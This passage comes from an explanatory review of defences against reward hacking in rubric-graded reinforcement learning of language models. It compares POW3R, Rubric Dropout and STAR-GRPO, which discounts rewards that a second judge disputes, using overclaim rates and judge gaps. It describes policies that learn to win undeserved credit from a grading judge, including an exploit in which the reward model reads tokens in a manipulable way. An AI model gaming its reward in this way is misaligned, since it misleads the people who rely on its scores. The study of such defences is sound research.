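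In Yang and colleagues' medical test with the 8-billion-parameter policy, POW3R did worse than no intervention. Its late average was 27.0, compared with 28.2 without intervention, and it scored lower at every checkpoint they compared. Its overclaim fraction was also higher, at 42.2% compared with 40.4%. The peak scores were nearly equal, at 31.0 for POW3R and 31.2 without intervention, so POW3R also fell behind mainly after the peak.

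The difference of 1.2 points isn't decisive evidence about POW3R, because it comes from one run of each kind. Yang and colleagues also left out two parts of the original method. They didn't balance weights within categories of criteria, because their data had no category labels, and they didn't smooth the weights over time. Smoothing might have made POW3R slower to amplify a new trick.

### Discounting rewards that a second judge disputes

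Dropout ignores criteria without regard to whether the judge graded them correctly. Tian and colleagues use a second judge to decide which rewards deserve less influence. They trained Qwen3-4B on RubricHub's medical prompts and gave three outside models separate jobs:

- GPT-4o-mini graded each answer against the rubric, and its score remained the reward.
- Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite rated the answer from 0 to 1 without seeing the rubric.
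- Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded answers to HealthBench Hard and took no part in training.

The method, STAR-GRPO, compares the first two scores. If $D$ is GPT-4o-mini's score minus Gemini's, the answer's weight is

$$w = \exp\left(-2\,\max\left(0,\ \frac{D}{0.1}-1.645\right)\right)$$

An answer keeps its full weight unless GPT-4o-mini scores it more than about 0.16 higher than Gemini does. Above that threshold, the weight falls quickly, to 0.49 at a difference of 0.2 and 0.07 at 0.3.

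The weight affects the group's baseline as well as the answer's own update. Take the earlier example of a false award, in which four answers deserve 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.5 but the first one receives 0.7. If Gemini gives each answer the score it deserves, the first answer's weight is 0.07 and the others keep a weight of 1. The table uses a simple weighted average to show the effect:

| Answer | Reward | Distance from ordinary average | Weight | Distance from weighted average, times weight |
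|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | +0.125 | 0.07 | +0.011 |
| 2 | 0.5 | −0.075 | 1 | −0.037 |
| 3 | 0.6 | +0.025 | 1 | +0.063 |
| 4 | 0.5 | −0.075 | 1 | −0.037 |

The best answer, number 3, now has the largest positive value, and the falsely rewarded first answer has almost no influence. Reducing only the first answer's update would have left the baseline at 0.575, and the other three would still have been at a disadvantage.

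The real method replaces the weighted average with a more robust estimate and limits the size of each update. It also scales down the whole group's update when its average weight is low, and skips the group when the weights add up to less than 2 out of a possible 16. At most about 11% of groups were too unreliable to use.

These are the results on HealthBench Hard:

| Measure | Ordinary GRPO | STAR-GRPO | Change |
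|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini's score | 0.5640 | 0.5492 | −0.0148 |
| Sonnet's score | 0.2706 | 0.3174 | +0.0469 |
| Gap between them | 0.2935 | 0.2318 | −0.0617 |
| Overclaim fraction | 0.2464 | 0.2204 | −0.0260 |

About three quarters of the reduction in the gap came from Sonnet's higher score, and the rest from GPT-4o-mini's lower one. This is better than narrowing the gap only by slowing the policy's learning, but 79% of the gap and 89% of the overclaims remained.

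Tian and colleagues report these figures for a single checkpoint, without error bars. The gain of 4.7 points is larger than the 3.1-point difference between Yang and colleagues' two dropout runs, which used the same starting model, training prompts, benchmark and judges. Chance is therefore a less likely explanation, but two runs give only a rough idea of how much results vary.

Besides discounting disputed rewards, STAR-GRPO also uses a different baseline from ordinary GRPO and limits large updates. When a call to GPT-4o-mini failed, ordinary GRPO gave the answer a reward of zero and kept it in the group, whereas STAR-GRPO excluded it. If such failures were common, some of the gain could have come from excluding those answers. The effects of these changes can't be separated because the medical comparison has only two policies.

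### Would it be enough to reward the second judge's score?

If Gemini's rating contains useful information, a developer could train on it directly, or on the average of the two scores. The medical experiment includes neither option, so it doesn't show that the more complicated weighting is necessary.

The rubric seems worth keeping. In Gunjal and colleagues' HealthBench experiment, training on a plain rating worked much worse than training on rubrics written from reference answers, although HealthBench favours rubric training. A policy trained on Gemini's rating alone could also learn to exploit Gemini. Under STAR-GRPO, a high rating from Gemini can only prevent the rubric reward from being reduced, not increase it. Averaging the two scores would keep the rubric, and would be a more interesting comparison with STAR-GRPO than training on Gemini's rating alone.

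Tian and colleagues' other experiment, on a different exploit, offers indirect evidence against the weighting. The reward model read the policy's tokens in two ways, one of which could be manipulated. Ordinary GRPO trained only on the safer reading raised the score under that reading by 3.24 points, while STAR-GRPO, which also rewarded the safer reading, raised it by 1.78. The evidence is inconclusive because each method had only one run and the two runs averaged their losses over tokens differently, but it shows that the weighting should be compared with ordinary GRPO trained only on the safer reading.

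### Cost, reach and the remaining gap

| Method | Extra judge calls | What it can respond to | Gap remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-internalization gap | None | A policy that stops getting closer to its rubric-guided answers | Whatever gap exists when training stops |
| Log-reading agent | None; about $0.05 to read a run | Patterns visible in the answers | Not applicable, since it only reports an onset |
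| Rubric Dropout (8B, half dropped) | None | Tricks that depend on particular criteria | Medicine 38.4 of 40.3 points; science 29.5 of 37.2 |
| STAR-GRPO (4B) | One per training answer | Scores that a second judge finds too high | Medicine 23.2 of 29.4 points |

The two medical gaps aren't directly comparable, because the policies differed in size and the two papers measured the gap differently.

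With 16 answers to each of 64 prompts, STAR-GRPO adds 1,024 ratings to every training step. A developer could instead spend the money for those ratings on a better training judge. That may well remove more false credit than a discount based on a second cheap judge, since GPT-OSS-120B's scores stayed close to the panel's in Mahmoud and colleagues' runs. Fan and Yoon's MetaRubric has the training judge itself check the evidence for each criterion.

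Only STAR-GRPO's second judge, Gemini, could detect a fault that the rubric omits, because it rates the whole answer. If an answer meets every criterion but is full of false claims, Gemini may rate it low and so reduce its influence on training. The results don't show whether this happened, because Sonnet graded the finished policies against HealthBench's rubrics. Testing it would require comparing whole answers without a rubric.

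None of these methods directly prevents easy points from making up for a missed clinical decision. Dropout still adds up the remaining criteria, and on some steps the mask removes the emergency criterion. ProRubric addresses this problem by changing how the criteria combine.

Stopping at the right time may help more than dropout against false credit that builds up late in a run. In Yang and colleagues' science runs, the 8-billion-parameter policy without dropout peaked at 67.5, while the best dropout policy averaged 57.4 late in training. Choosing the peak inflates a score slightly, but that can't explain a 10-point gap. The two methods also work together, since the policy trained with dropout peaked at 69.8 and its score fell less when training ran too long.
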